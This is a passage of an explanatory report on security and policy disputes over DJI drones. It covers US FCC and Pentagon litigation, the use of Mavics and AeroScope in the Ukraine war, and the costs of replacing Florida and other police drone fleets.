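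### Local data mode and DJI's servers

DJI's main technical answer to the fear of spying is local data mode, which it announced less than two weeks after the Army's order in 2017. The mode stops the flight app from sending or receiving anything over the internet. The drone still flies, because the controller communicates with it directly by radio, but the pilot loses online maps, live streaming and notices about new flight restrictions. FTI, a consultancy that DJI hired, reported in 2020 that the mode worked as intended. In June 2024 DJI also stopped American users from uploading their flight records to its servers.

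These protections are useful, and an owner can partly check the first by watching whether the phone or controller sends any traffic. But DJI still controls updates, and a later version of the app could change what local data mode does.

DJI's servers are a separate risk that tests of a drone may miss. In February 2026 The Verge reported that the owner of a DJI Romo, a robot vacuum cleaner, had tried to steer it with a game controller and found that DJI's servers gave the owner access to about 7,000 other Romos around the world. The owner could see live video and floor plans of strangers' homes. The servers checked that a user had logged in but not which vacuums belonged to that user. DJI confirmed the fault and fixed it on the servers that month.

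The vacuums use a different app from the drones, and the flaw does not show that anyone could reach a DJI drone in the same way. But in 2018 the Israeli security company Check Point disclosed a comparable weakness in DJI's login system that could have exposed a drone customer's flight logs, photos and, for some business users, live video. DJI had fixed it by then and found no sign that anyone had used it. OnDefend lists the drones, controllers, apps, circuit boards and radio signals as tested in 2026, but has no separate entry for the servers.

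### The review Congress provided for

The defense act for 2025, which became law on December 23, 2024, gave a national security agency one year to determine whether DJI's equipment posed an unacceptable risk. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to add the equipment to its Covered List if an agency found such a risk or if no agency made a determination in time. DJI could therefore avoid listing only if an agency reviewed its equipment by the deadline and found no unacceptable risk. Listed equipment cannot receive new FCC authorizations, which most devices with a radio need before anyone can import or sell them in the United States.

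DJI wrote to five agencies in March, June and December 2025 to ask for the review, according to DroneXL's *DJI takes FCC to court* (2026). PetaPixel's *6 Months Later, DJI Says US Government Still Hasn’t Started Its Mandated* (2025) reports that the company warned in June that it could face a ban "through no fault of our own". No agency publicly began examining DJI's products.

On December 21, two days before the deadline, a group of agencies convened by the White House issued a determination about foreign-made drones in general. The next day, the FCC added foreign-made drones to the Covered List, along with all of DJI's communications and video equipment. DJI's *Petitioners’ Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026) says the agencies neither mentioned the company nor analyzed any of its products. The FCC's *Respondents’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) says the agencies did cover DJI, because they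 expressly included the equipment that Congress had named in the defense act.

Both descriptions can be accurate. The agencies covered DJI by referring to a section of the act, and their published reasoning concerns what foreign makers "could" do under pressure from their governments. They cited possible surveillance, data theft and attacks over American territory, and the need for a strong domestic industry. This may satisfy the legal requirement for a determination, though DJI has questioned whether it does. It was not the kind of technical review DJI had asked for, and it identified no flaw in a DJI drone.

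DJI estimates that the listing could cost it about $1.5 billion in 2026. It attributes $700 million of that to 14 products, only five of them drones, whose recent authorizations the FCC set aside. Another $860 million would come from the 25 products it had planned to launch.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

DJI's older lawsuit concerns a different list, the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" under Section 1260H of the defense act for 2021. DJI has been on it since October 2022. Companies on the list cannot contract with the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security. A company can be listed even if the Chinese army doesn't own it, for example if it contributes to China's defense industry and knowingly receives certain kinds of state help. DJI has said that the Chinese military neither owns nor controls it.

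DJI sued in October 2024, and the Pentagon listed it again in January 2025. Judge Paul Friedman upheld that listing in September 2025, and DJI appealed. DroneXL (2026) reports that Friedman rejected most of the Pentagon's specific claims about DJI but found enough to support the label.

On August 14, 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reversed part of Friedman's decision. Judge Garcia (2026) wrote for the three-judge panel in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*. The panel rejected three of DJI's four arguments.

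DJI first argued that the Pentagon should have given it notice before the listing. To win on this point, DJI had to show that the listing had largely shut it out of its business. The court rejected the argument because DJI was, by its own account, still the market leader, even though it had lost major customers and several states had stopped their agencies from using its drones. DJI also complained that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which DJI said had the same Chinese government status. The court rejected this too, because the Pentagon does not have to investigate every similar company before listing one.

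The third argument concerned DJI's status as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a title China's economic planning agency had given to 1,636 companies in its announcement. The Pentagon relied on a news article about the subsidies and tax breaks that come with the title. DJI's lawyers said the company had never received any help through it, but they cited no evidence in the record, and the court found the Pentagon's inference reasonable. The legal standard is low because a court asks only whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate, and it need not agree with the conclusion.

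DJI won on the question of whether it contributes to China's defense industry. The Pentagon's report has a section on this, but in the public version everything below the heading is blacked out. Friedman had not read the secret version and had relied instead on the government's courtroom arguments and on facts from elsewhere in the report. Under a long-standing rule, a court must judge an agency by the reasons the agency gave, and Garcia found "no publicly stated rationale" for this part of the decision. The hidden reasons might have nothing to do with the facts the government's lawyers later put forward.

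The case went back to the district court, which may read the classified section and still uphold the listing. DJI remains on the list in the meantime. In Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*, a DJI spokesperson says the court found insufficient evidence in the public record. This overstates the ruling somewhat, since the appeals court objected that nobody could tell what the Pentagon's reasons were and did not weigh the evidence on this point.

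Winning the rest of the case might not help DJI much. In June 2026 the Pentagon published a new list with new reasons for including the company, among them a Chinese government award called "Single Champion" and an alleged affiliation with the People's Armed Police. The appeals court said it was unclear whether those reasons had factual support or would be enough alone. It also left open whether the law requires a separate finding that DJI "contributes" at all, because both sides had assumed that it does. If a later court decided that no such finding is required, the Pentagon might not need the secret section. None of these legal tests depends on whether DJI's drones are secure, so a company could make secure drones and still belong on the list.

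### The petition against the FCC

On January 21, 2026, DJI asked the FCC to reconsider its Covered List decision. On February 20, it petitioned against the decision in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for western states. In the petition, DJI (2026) argues that the FCC exceeded its authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process.

The court has first had to consider whether DJI sued too early. The FCC asked it on March 6 to dismiss the petition, arguing that DJI's request for reconsideration was still pending and that DJI had to take the staff's decision to the full Commission before going to court. DJI replied on April 15 that the ban had taken effect immediately and that, because the FCC has no deadline for answering the request, making the company wait for an answer could let the agency avoid judicial review indefinitely.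 DJI asked the court to keep the case open for six months instead of dismissing it.

The FCC appears to have the stronger procedural argument. The statute requires review by the full Commission before a party can go to court, and the law firm Wiley's *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* describes this as the usual rule for staff decisions. But DJI's worry about delay is reasonable, particularly when a year's product launches depend on the outcome. A dismissal on these grounds would not decide whether the ban is lawful, and DJI could return to court once the Commission had ruled.

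DJI discussed the OnDefend study with FCC lawyers on May 19 and, at their request, filed a copy in the official record on June 9. In *Opportunity for Comment on Ex Parte Filing by SZ DJI Technology Co* (2026), the FCC invited public comment on the study until August 28. This gave critics a useful chance to challenge the testing in detail, but it came almost six months after the listing. Neither the FCC nor the Ninth Circuit appears to have ruled yet.

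### Secret evidence or a public finding

The Pentagon opposed DJI's petition to the FCC in April 2026, saying that it had taken part in the agencies' review and that certain DJI technologies posed an "unacceptable risk", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Defense Department Urges FCC to Oppose DJI Petition Over Security Risks* (2026). DroneXL adds that the Pentagon cited classified and unclassified intelligence, including a classified annex sent to Congress on April 3. The date leaves the courts to decide whether the agencies already had the annex's intelligence in December. If they did, it may help justify their decision. Anything they learned afterward could support a new listing, but it should not justify the old one under the rule that DJI used successfully in Washington.

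There are good reasons to keep some evidence secret. If an informer inside DJI had reported cooperation with Chinese intelligence, publishing the details could endanger that person. If American analysts had found a hidden function, publishing it could teach others to use it or help DJI hide the next one better. A government can also act on a risk before an attack happens. Congress accepted part of this reasoning in 2024, when it allowed judges in Section 1260H cases to read classified evidence without the listed company present. The law firm White & Case notes that courts already defer strongly to agencies on national security findings.

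DJI cannot answer evidence it has never seen, so a mistaken identity, a bad translation or a flaw that DJI fixed years ago could remain in a secret file indefinitely. Such mistakes are a realistic possibility. On August 7, 2026, another judge blocked the Pentagon from applying its "Chinese military company" label to the biotechnology firm WuXi AppTec after finding all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The ruling does not show what is in DJI's file, but it is a reason for a judge to read the file before relying on it.

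Police departments also have reason to want a public finding. If the classified evidence concerns a flaw in certain models, the departments flying them need to know which models are affected and what to switch off. The FCC has let owners keep using existing DJI drones, so either the evidence does not indicate an immediate danger in those drones or the government has decided to tolerate one. Agencies regularly publish the affected products, severity and likely consequences of a flaw without explaining how to exploit it, and they could do the same here. Evidence about DJI's relationship with the Chinese state would be harder to summarize without exposing a source.

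Secret evidence is a better basis for the government's own purchases than for a ban on sales to everyone else. The Pentagon can turn down a supplier on suspicion, as any customer can, and it has staff who are allowed to see the evidence. A farmer or a small-town fire chief has to accept the FCC's decision without seeing it, and may have no good substitute for the drone. The government should therefore have to justify the wider ban more fully in public, but so far it has given mostly general reasons.

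The appeals court in Washington has left the district judge in the Section 1260H case free to read the blacked-out pages and decide whether DJI or its lawyers may see any of them. One compromise would be to let lawyers with security clearances test the evidence without passing it to the company. If the evidence is technical, those lawyers would be at a disadvantage because they could not ask DJI's engineers whether it was true.

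## DJI drones in the war in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine fly large numbers of DJI drones, although DJI forbids its dealers to sell to any military. The usual model is the Mavic, a folding camera drone that fits in a cargo pocket. Soldiers use it mainly to find infantry and correct artillery fire, and sometimes to drop explosives. Ukrainian forces had flown Mavics for years before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, according to *Ukraine unveils new Mavic alternative, but Chinese dependence persists* (Laichter, 2026).

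Pilots in Ukraine have had to deal with decisions DJI has already made, including one to have every drone broadcast its pilot's position, while American agencies have mostly argued about what the company might do to its customers.

### How many Mavics each side flies

Neither army publishes a count of its DJI drones. In October 2023 Prime Minister Denys Shmyhal said Ukraine was buying about 60 percent of all the Mavics DJI made. DJI replied that Shmyhal had "no insight into DJI's production numbers" and that his statement bore no resemblance to reality (C4ISRNET, 2023). DJI has a reason to play down military sales, but it is also the only party that knows how many Mavics it makes. Ukraine's defense ministry did not respond when asked whether Shmyhal meant government purchases or unofficial ones.

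Contracts are firmer evidence. According to circuit.press, one of the ministry's purchasing agencies had ordered a total of 8,200 Mavics, including 1,000 of the 3T model, which has a thermal camera. The total bought must be well above that, because brigades, volunteers and foreign donors buy Mavics too.

The main Russian figure comes from a volunteer group that modifies DJI drones for the army. The group claimed to have modified 90,000 by August 2024 and 250,000 by the end of May 2025. Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of the Russian military, doubted the first figure, and according to DroneXL (2024), nobody can check it independently. Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, finds the numbers plausible. They work out to 500 to 560 drones a day across more than 400 service centers, or one or two per center. Even if the group's claim is true, 250,000 is not the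 size of Russia's fleet, because Ukrainian forces will have destroyed many of those drones and the group may have counted some twice if soldiers brought them back for a newer version.

Estimates of the Mavic's share also depend on what people count. In July 2025 Yehor Firsov, who commands a Ukrainian drone platoon, said Mavics did 90 percent of reconnaissance. Yaroslav Honchar, who heads the drone organization Aerorozvidka, said drones from Autel, another Chinese maker, were used less than 5 percent as much as Mavics. Both were giving impressions from experience, in RBC-Ukraine's *China halts Mavic drone sales*. NikVesti's *Shmyhal says Ukraine produces over 96% of drones for the frontline* reports that over 96 percent of 1.2 million drones bought through a state program were Ukrainian-made. The 90 and 96 percent figures can both be true because the second covers drones of every type, including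 the cheap attack drones that Ukraine builds in huge numbers and that fly only once, while Mavics are reused.

Ukraine's military told RBC-Ukraine that it had tested three Western reconnaissance drones, the Parrot Anafi USA, the Skydio X2 and the Teal Golden Eagle. It found them technically good but expensive, hard to maintain and difficult to keep supplied. The Pentagon had cleared versions of all three for purchase in 2020, as part of its first Blue UAS list of five drones, but this was evidently not enough to make them a substitute for DJI drones at the front.

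### The dispute over AeroScope

DJI developed AeroScope in 2017 to help airports, prisons and other authorities identify drones flying where they should not. Every DJI drone broadcasts its serial number or registration, its flight path and the location of its pilot, and an AeroScope receiver picks this up. DJI explains in *Get The Facts* that users cannot turn the signal off because that would defeat its purpose.

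Police can use the signal to find a careless hobbyist at an airport, but at the front an army can use it to aim artillery at the pilot. A spokesperson for a Ukrainian drone unit told C4ISRNET (2022) that Russian forces with AeroScope could find its pilots and begin targeting them within five or six minutes. It is unclear how many pilots they killed this way.

In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, wrote an open letter to DJI accusing Russian forces of using its products to guide missiles. According to TweakTown's *Ukraine wants DJI to ground its drones used by Russia*, he also asked the company to ground Russian-operated drones and stop AeroScope. According to DroneXL (2022), DJI replied that it designs all its products for civilian use, that they do not meet military specifications, and that the AeroScope function "cannot be turned off".

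Ukrainians also accused DJI of serving the two sides unequally. A social media post reproduced by DroneXL said many AeroScope receivers in Ukraine, including some that guarded nuclear plants, had stopped working. It called a technical problem possible but unlikely. The post also said Russian forces had relied on DJI's anti-drone technology since 2016, but DJI says it developed AeroScope in 2017, so the post's account of the history is not entirely reliable. DJI strongly denied disabling any receivers remotely. The accusation remains unproven. Receivers can lose power or internet access in a war without any action by DJI, and neither DJI nor the Ukrainian government has published an examination of the failed units.

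In spring 2022 DJI wrongly told The Verge that its drones encrypted the identification signal. Kevin Finisterre, who had earlier found DJI's exposed customer data, showed that they did not, and DroneXL (2022) reports that DJI's spokesman, Adam Lisberg, then said he had been misinformed. *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (2022) confirmed the finding for both of the radio systems it examined. The researchers in Bochum who tested DJI's drones also reached the same result independently, and CASA says that practically anyone can read the data. DJI now says it deliberately left the signal unencrypted and relied on a proprietary format that outsiders would struggle to understand, until other companies began selling receivers for it.

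The lack of encryption weakens part of Ukraine's case against DJI. Even if DJI had shut off every AeroScope unit in Russian hands, Russian forces could have built or bought another receiver without the company's help. Only a change to the drones could have hidden the pilots from every receiver.

DJI made such a change in 2023, when it switched to an encrypted signal and told AeroScope customers they would have to upgrade their equipment to keep detecting newer drones. An American competitor alleged that the upgrade would let DJI and the Chinese government hide drones by location or serial number. DJI called this illogical and pointed out that the encryption method, originally a Chinese standard, has been an international one since 2017. That answers the objection to the method but does not establish who holds the encryption keys, and the competitor's allegation remains unproven.

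### A sales ban with many ways around it

On April 26, 2022, DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine. It said it did so "not to make a statement about any country" but to make one about its principles (Gordon, 2022, *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia*). DJI also requires its dealers to certify regularly that they are obeying its ban on military sales, and it can drop any that are not.

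The drones kept arriving because DJI still sold them almost everywhere else. C4ISRNET found Mavic-series drones on Amazon in Europe for between €600 and several thousand euros, and shops there have no practical way to learn whether a customer will take a drone to the front. A New York Times analysis of customs data from the first half of 2023 found that Ukraine got its Chinese drones and parts mainly through European intermediaries, while Chinese trading firms shipped at least $14.5 million worth of drone equipment to Russia. The suspension was a real use of DJI's control over supply, but its main effect was to make buyers go through intermediaries.

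In May 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said, "Chinese Mavic is open for Russians but is closed for Ukrainians", and alleged that Chinese representatives were at production lines in Russia, according to The Kyiv Independent's *China cuts drone sales to Ukraine, West but continues supplying Russia*. Mazurenko (2025) reports in *Bloomberg* that China said it regulates exports of goods with military uses and rejected "baseless accusations".

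Ukraine could still buy Mavics. In early June, dev.ua reported that the defense ministry was buying almost 500 million hryvnias' worth, enough for about 2,500 Mavic 3Ts at that spring's price of about 200,000 hryvnias (roughly $4,800) each. A year earlier, the same model had cost about 150,000 hryvnias. The military told RBC-Ukraine that unofficial restrictions by Chinese manufacturers had made deliveries slower, more expensive and more complicated.

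DJI's product cycle probably explains some of the shortage. The company ended production of the Mavic 3 series that spring, and one of dev.ua's sources blamed the rising price on DJI gradually cutting output to push buyers toward the more expensive Matrice 4T. An instruction from the Chinese government probably also contributed, but no published evidence separates its effect from that of DJI's commercial decisions.

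### Flight limits and modified firmware

DJI's software limits where its drones can fly and how high. In 2017, the company created a no-fly zone over most of Iraq and Syria to keep fighters from using its drones as weapons. The software was meant to keep drones there on the ground, even though they still worked. This is the clearest wartime example of a maker using its control over products it had already sold.

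In March 2022, DJI said that it could not deactivate individual drones but could impose restrictions like these, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ukraine calls on Chinese drone maker DJI to stop use by Russia*. A no-fly zone over Ukraine would have been a poor response to Fedorov's request, since it would have affected both Ukrainian and Russian pilots. DJI's statement that it could not deactivate individual drones also offers limited reassurance, since a later update could add that ability.

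Pilots on both sides responded by changing the software. In May 2022, programmers released a free program that let Ukrainian pilots switch off the identification signal. It used a setting already in DJI's firmware, so the company's claim that the function could not be turned off was false. C4ISRNET reports that researchers had known this since 2018. Other Ukrainian units used different programs for the same purpose.

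A Ukrainian officer and a drone researcher then told C4ISRNET that DJI had begun making drones whose firmware no longer let users turn the signal off. The officer said these drones started to appear around June. Both spoke anonymously, and DJI did not respond to the outlet's questions. Their account is believable because it matches DJI's stated policy that no user should be able to disable the signal. If it is correct, DJI used its control over firmware to restore a signal that was helping Russian artillery find Ukrainian pilots. DJI may not have intended to help Russia, since airports and prisons also relied on the signal.

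Ordinary software updates therefore became risky for soldiers. The post about failed AeroScope units advised Ukrainian owners not to install any updates.

In the summer of 2023, a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front presented "1001", its own version of DJI's firmware. It stops the drone from identifying itself, removes the limits on how high, how far and where it can fly, and helps it cope with false satellite positioning signals. Soldiers can't download the firmware and have to bring their drones to an approved service center, where a technician installs it from a laptop that the group supplies. Shakirov thinks the group does this to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukrainians.

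The arrangement freed Russian units from many of DJI's limits but made them dependent on the group, which wrote the updates, ran the servers and chose which centers got a laptop. According to Shakirov, nobody could remove the firmware once it was installed, so a unit that lost confidence in the group could not return its drones to DJI's version.

### The attack on the Russian distributor

In July 2025, unidentified attackers broke into the group's servers, displayed a false message on the laptops in the service centers and shut the servers down. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that the group told operators to disconnect their laptops as a precaution. The group called the risk that the attackers had tampered with the firmware "extremely low". It later said it had checked the versions installed during the week before the attack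 and found no changes, but no outsider has confirmed this.

The service centers could not modify new drones during the pause. Shakirov estimates from the group's own figures that each day of the pause prevented the conversion of 500 to 560 drones, although Russian units could also use other modified firmware. There are no reports that the attackers took over any drones, and no evidence that drones already carrying the firmware stopped flying. The Record found the full effect unclear.

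A third party carried out the attack by getting into a distributor's system, and DJI had no known part in it. The intruders apparently reached the machines that supplied software to hundreds of service centers. If they had quietly altered the firmware instead of announcing themselves with a message, they might have put a backdoor into thousands of Russian drones. Shakirov guesses that Ukrainian military intelligence was responsible, but nobody had claimed the attack when he wrote.

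Ukrainian military intelligence did claim a similar operation in February 2024, against another Russian project that modified drone software. Kyiv Post, apparently describing the same attack, reports that Russian forces lost access to their drones, but Shakirov says only that users could not update their controllers through the project's servers. Shakirov's account fits better with an attack on an update service, since a drone does not normally need its update server to fly.

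### Quadrupeds in the war

Four-legged robots have had a far smaller role than drones. At a Russian arms fair in August 2022, a local company showed one with an antitank launcher on its back, and observers soon recognized it as a Unitree Go1 covered in black cloth. Public evidence that the armed version reached the front is lacking. Two years later, AFP described a demonstration in Ukraine of a scouting robot called BAD One, supplied by a British company. Some observers thought, based on its appearance, that it was a Unitree Go2 under another name.

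Foreign Policy reported in June 2022 that the mine-clearance charity HALO Trust planned to use a Boston Dynamics Spot robot to remove unexploded munitions near Kyiv.

The Go1's undisclosed tunnel was running in 2022, so the robot at the Russian arms fair may well have had it. No one has reported any use of the tunnel in the war.

### Ukraine's replacements for the Mavic

Ukrainian companies had developed at least ten alternatives to the Mavic by mid-2025. The first few thousand Ukrainian-made replacements had reached the front by that November, according to Velhan's *Ukraine replaces DJI Mavic as new domestically produced drones arrive at front*. In January 2026 Fedorov, by then defense minister, promised troops a Ukrainian drone with the same camera as the Mavic and a longer range. DroneXL (2026) took the promise as a sign that Ukraine had achieved the independence from China that its drone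 industry had predicted the previous summer.

That was premature, since in November 2026 the defense ministry was still testing reconnaissance drones from nine Ukrainian makers and called the Mavic one of the basic reconnaissance tools at the front. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Міноборони та Brave1 випробували українські розвідувальні дрони на заміну Mavic* reports that makers whose drones passed were moving on to government contracts. The Mavic's share of reconnaissance has probably fallen since Firsov estimated it at 90 percent, but no one has published a comparable figure for 2026.

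Dependence on China is only one reason for the change. Attack drones now make a much wider strip of land deadly, so crews want to work from farther back. Both sides also jam radio and satellite signals heavily. The ministry therefore wants a drone that can fly for at least 60 minutes, up from the 40 minutes the military asked for in 2025, and that still works without satellite positioning. A simple copy of the Mavic would not meet these requirements, though the ministry wants the controls to feel familiar.

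When a drone is built in Ukraine, its updates also come under the control of a company within the Ukrainian government's reach, so the government can demand changes that DJI refused to make. Ukrainian makers still depend on some Chinese parts, however. Fulco, in *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain*, reports that the country has drastically reduced its reliance on these parts since 2022 but cannot yet replace some essential ones at the scale and cost it needs.

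Cost may determine how quickly other drones replace the Mavic. In September 2026 the Ukrainian company Vyriy presented the Slavic, a reconnaissance drone with a range of up to 30 kilometers, about twice the Mavic's. Vyriy says that seven units have tried it in combat and that a Mavic pilot can learn to fly it in less than a day. Laichter notes that the company disclosed neither a price nor a production target.

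## Police fleets and the cost of replacing them

From January 1, 2023, police in Florida could no longer fly drones from makers the state had not approved, and DJI was not on the approved list. The deadline came from the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to the use of drones by government agencies* (2021). Its sponsor, State Senator Tom Wright, a former police dog handler, wanted to let officers fly drones in more situations, but the act also required the state's Department of Management Services to publish a list of approved makers. Wright says the department copied the Pentagon's Blue UAS list.

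On April 5, 2023, the department replaced the list with a rule that sets security requirements and bars drones from companies based in a "foreign country of concern", such as China. The rule allowed more manufacturers but still excluded DJI. The Miami Herald's *Florida police aren't happy that DeSantis administration rule grounds popular drones* reports that many agencies had grounded their fleets by then. Seven of these agencies grounded a total of 188 drones, according to the Herald, a Senate hearing transcript in DroneXL (2023) and a later article in DroneXL (2025).

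| Agency | Drones grounded |
|---|---|
| Broward County Sheriff's Office | 63 |
| Miami-Dade Fire Rescue | 41 |
| Collier County Sheriff's Office | 31 |
| Orange County Sheriff's Office | 19 of 25 |
| Hillsborough County Sheriff's Office | 15 of 16 |
| State fire and explosives investigators | 12 |
| Tampa Police Department | 7 |

There is no public statewide count of the grounded drones. News reports often value them at $200 million, but that figure is Wright's own estimate and looks much too high. The fleets in Broward, Collier and Miami-Dade were together worth about $1 million, or about $7,400 per drone. At that price, $200 million would buy about 27,000 drones, but Broward, a large department, had 63. Wright may also have counted software, training and accessories.

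### What the departments said about the replacements

On March 14, 2023, officers from across the state testified before Wright's Senate committee. Sergeant David Cruz said the Orlando police had flown DJI drones for five years without a failure, then had five failures in about 18 months with drones from two approved makers, which repaired them under warranty. Colonel Robert Allen of the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office described a battery from a new replacement drone that caught fire on the floor of a deputy's car while unplugged. A Collier County sergeant said her office's three replacements were not safe to fly at night, and that the office could not find any drones to fly indoors except DJI's.

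These witnesses knew their equipment, but they had come to ask for more time. Cruz also did not say how often either kind of drone had flown. DroneXL, which opposes the ban, later attributed Orlando's five failures to Palm Beach as well, although Allen had reported only the fire.

The complaints are also from early 2023, and American drones seem to have improved since. The City of Spokane's *Purchase of Skydio X10 drone platforms* (2026) calls the X10 nearly identical in function to the DJI drone that police in Spokane, Washington, already fly. The police had a reason to praise the X10, since they were asking for money to buy it, but the Orlando police also went back to American drones. Carchidi (2026), in *Orlando approves $6.8M for first responder drone program*, reports that the city council agreed in February 2026 to buy them 11 Skydios.

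Estimates of the extra cost vary widely. Wright cited an Interior Department memo that put the drones on the Pentagon's list at 8 to 14 times the price of DJI's. According to DroneXL, Seminole County's fire department paid $10,000 to $15,000 for each replacement, four to six times the roughly $2,500 price of a DJI drone. But the same article lists DJI's Matrice 30T, a professional model with a thermal camera, at $11,656 to $13,481 and the Skydio X10 at $16,000 to $20,000, a difference of only 20 to 70 percent before Skydio's annual software fees. The ratio depends mostly on which drone a department has to replace, and departments with the cheapest drones face the steepest increase because American makers offer little at that price.

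### How much Florida paid

In 2023 the Florida legislature set aside about $25 million for replacements. At first the state paid only the remaining value of each old drone, based on its flight hours, so departments with heavily used drones got little. DroneXL says fire departments got nothing. In 2024 the legislature changed the terms, and police, fire and ambulance services could then claim up to $25,000 for each new drone under the Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *Drone Replacement Program* if they handed in a working old one. The department wanted proof of purchase, so its *Drone Replacement Program FAQs* (2024) exclude donated drones.

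The fund could pay for 1,000 drones at $25,000 each. Agencies had claimed all of it by October 15, 2025, according to the Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *FY25-26 Drone Replacement Program* (2025).

Police in Lakeland, a city between Tampa and Orlando, grounded their five Chinese-made drones in 2022. In February 2025 the city commission approved $162,095 for five new ones, of which the state grant would cover $125,000, according to the City of Lakeland's *Approval of Drone Replacement Program Financial Assistance Agreement with FDLE* (2025). Four were Skydios, supplied through the police equipment company Axon, at a price of $25,000 each for three years, according to Moore's *Police to replace China-made drones with American gear*. The fifth was an indoor model for the tactical team from the Seattle company BRINC. Insurance, pilot software and evidence storage would cost about $12,000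 a year.

The city's memo does not make clear whether the total includes those running costs, but the numbers fit if it does:

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Four Skydio drones | $100,000 |
| Insurance, software and evidence storage | about $36,000 |
| One BRINC drone (the remainder) | about $26,000 |
| Total | $162,095 |
| State grant | −$125,000 |
| Lakeland's share | $37,095 |

Lakeland probably pays about $12,400 a year for five drones, a modest sum that the police can take from money forfeited in criminal cases. This assumes that running costs are included. If they were extra, the BRINC drone would have cost about $62,000, which seems unlikely, and Lakeland's share would be about $73,000.

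However, the grant pays only once. An assistant police chief told the commission that the department was starting to look for money to update or replace the drones after three years. Buying the same package again without a grant would cost about $54,000 a year. Lakeland also had no police drones for more than two years.

Other departments received varying amounts of help from the program. Grimm (2025), in *FDLE Drone Replacement Program*, told the small city of Belle Isle that its police would get a Skydio X10 at no cost, though the memo does not discuss expenses in later years. At the time of the hearing, Broward planned to replace its 63 drones with three and wait for better ones.

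The Orlando purchase is far larger. Orlando Weekly puts it at $6.83 million, or $759,322 a year, which implies a nine-year term and about $69,000 per drone each year. That covers a system that sends drones to emergency calls and links them to the police's crime center, so the price is a poor guide to the cost of replacing a DJI drone. Orlando bought the system by extending its Axon contract for in-car cameras, which shows how a city can come to depend on a new supplier. Lakeland chose Skydio partly because it was the only compliant maker whose drones worked with the city's existing Axon system. Each city still relies on one company's updates and prices, though that company is now American rather than Chinese.

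### The evidence Florida collected

At the hearing, Wright repeatedly asked the head of the Department of Management Services, Pedro Allende, for proof that DJI drones sent data to China. Allende offered none, but he gave other reasons for caution. He cited the federal agencies that had restricted DJI, accusations against Huawei, and a 2008 incident in which an infected memory stick spread a virus through American military networks. He also argued that Florida was a "high-value target" because of its many military bases and defense companies.

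Florida then had an unusual chance to study drones that had spent years in ordinary police work, conditions that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. The University of South Florida was to examine the first two working drones of each make and model that agencies surrendered, and the state would destroy the rest, according to Miami-Dade County's *Resolution No. R-1065-24* (2024). But the state collected only the drone bodies and told agencies to keep the controllers. The controller or phone is the part that normally connects to the internet, so the researchers would have needed to get controllers elsewhere to see what a complete system sent.

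In November 2023, the researcher in charge of the study told a television station that it would take eight months. Two years later, DroneXL searched for results and found none. Florida has therefore not publicly justified its rule with the study it arranged for that purpose. The lack of published results does not prove that the drones were secure, since the university may have given the state a private report or never finished the study.

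In November 2025, the US Special Operations Command began collecting more than 500 of the surrendered drones for troops to fly and shoot down in training. Technicians were first replacing the software so that the drones could not contact outside networks. The military's use of the drones therefore does not prove that they were never dangerous, although DroneXL considers it proof. A police department could not easily have replaced the software itself.

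### Other states

Florida's rule was expensive mainly because it grounded drones that still worked. Two other states acted in the same year with less disruption. Officer Magazine's *Compromised Air Space* (2023) reports that Arkansas gave police until 2027 to phase out Chinese drones, and that Tennessee barred government bodies from buying drones not on the federal list. Under either law, a department could keep flying drones it already owned, probably until they wore out, but any security risk would also last longer.

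Few states have helped with the cost. According to Police1, Virginia was the second state after Florida to set up grants for replacing drones, and North Dakota approved $9 million in May 2025. Gates reports in *How a DJI Ban Could Impact the Drone Industry* that in January 2026 New York barred the state and its municipalities from buying drones and some other technology from companies with close ties to foreign governments.

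The federal import ban now puts pressure on police everywhere, though they can keep flying the drones they have. Spokane's police say they can no longer get new parts for their Chinese drones or replace them, and the city expected to pay about $28,000 for each Skydio drone and then be reimbursed. In September 2026 the sheriff's office in Ocean County, New Jersey, still carried a DJI Matrice 300 in a custom-built bed in the back of an SUV, as a photograph published with Diaz shows. A department that switches makers may also have to replace such fittings.

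### DJI drones in British police forces

British police had also come to rely on DJI. In June 2022 Fraser Sampson, then the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, wrote to the 43 regional forces of England and Wales and four other bodies about their cameras, according to his office's *The use of overt surveillance camera systems in public places* (2023). Of the 31 that said they flew camera drones, 23 knew of security or ethical concerns about DJI, which made their drones, according to Security World Market's *Strong concerns by UK commissioner on police use of Chinese cameras*. Computing's *British police vulnerable to Chinese spying, commissioner warns* cites a count by The Telegraph that DJI had made two-thirds of the camera drones in police use.

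Sampson warned that the police estate was "shot through with Chinese surveillance cameras". The survey supports this claim about what the police owned, but it did not test whether any camera had leaked data. Sampson first reported from the survey that at least two forces used body cameras from the Chinese company Hikvision, but later corrected the number to none. If the error came from the forces' answers, those forces did not know which cameras their officers were wearing.

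A second survey, in March 2023, focused on drones. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *2023 survey of law enforcement use of uncrewed aerial vehicles* (2023) records replies from 36 of 47 forces, three of which had no drones. UKAuthority's *Survey prompts concerns over police use of drones* reports that 62 percent controlled their drones from a standalone device. This is a cheap and sensible precaution. DroneDJ's *UK study of police drones urges creation of national rules* reports that Sampson still found weaknesses in how forces bought drones, updated their firmware and managed what they recorded.

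It is unclear how many forces have replaced their DJI drones, because there appears to be no public count from after 2023. Forces are not giving up drones altogether. *London to use crime-fighting drones to tackle phone thefts tarnishing city's image* (Tahir, 2026) describes the Metropolitan Police's plans to use more drones, but the published plans do not identify the maker.

### Who has bought Unitree's robots

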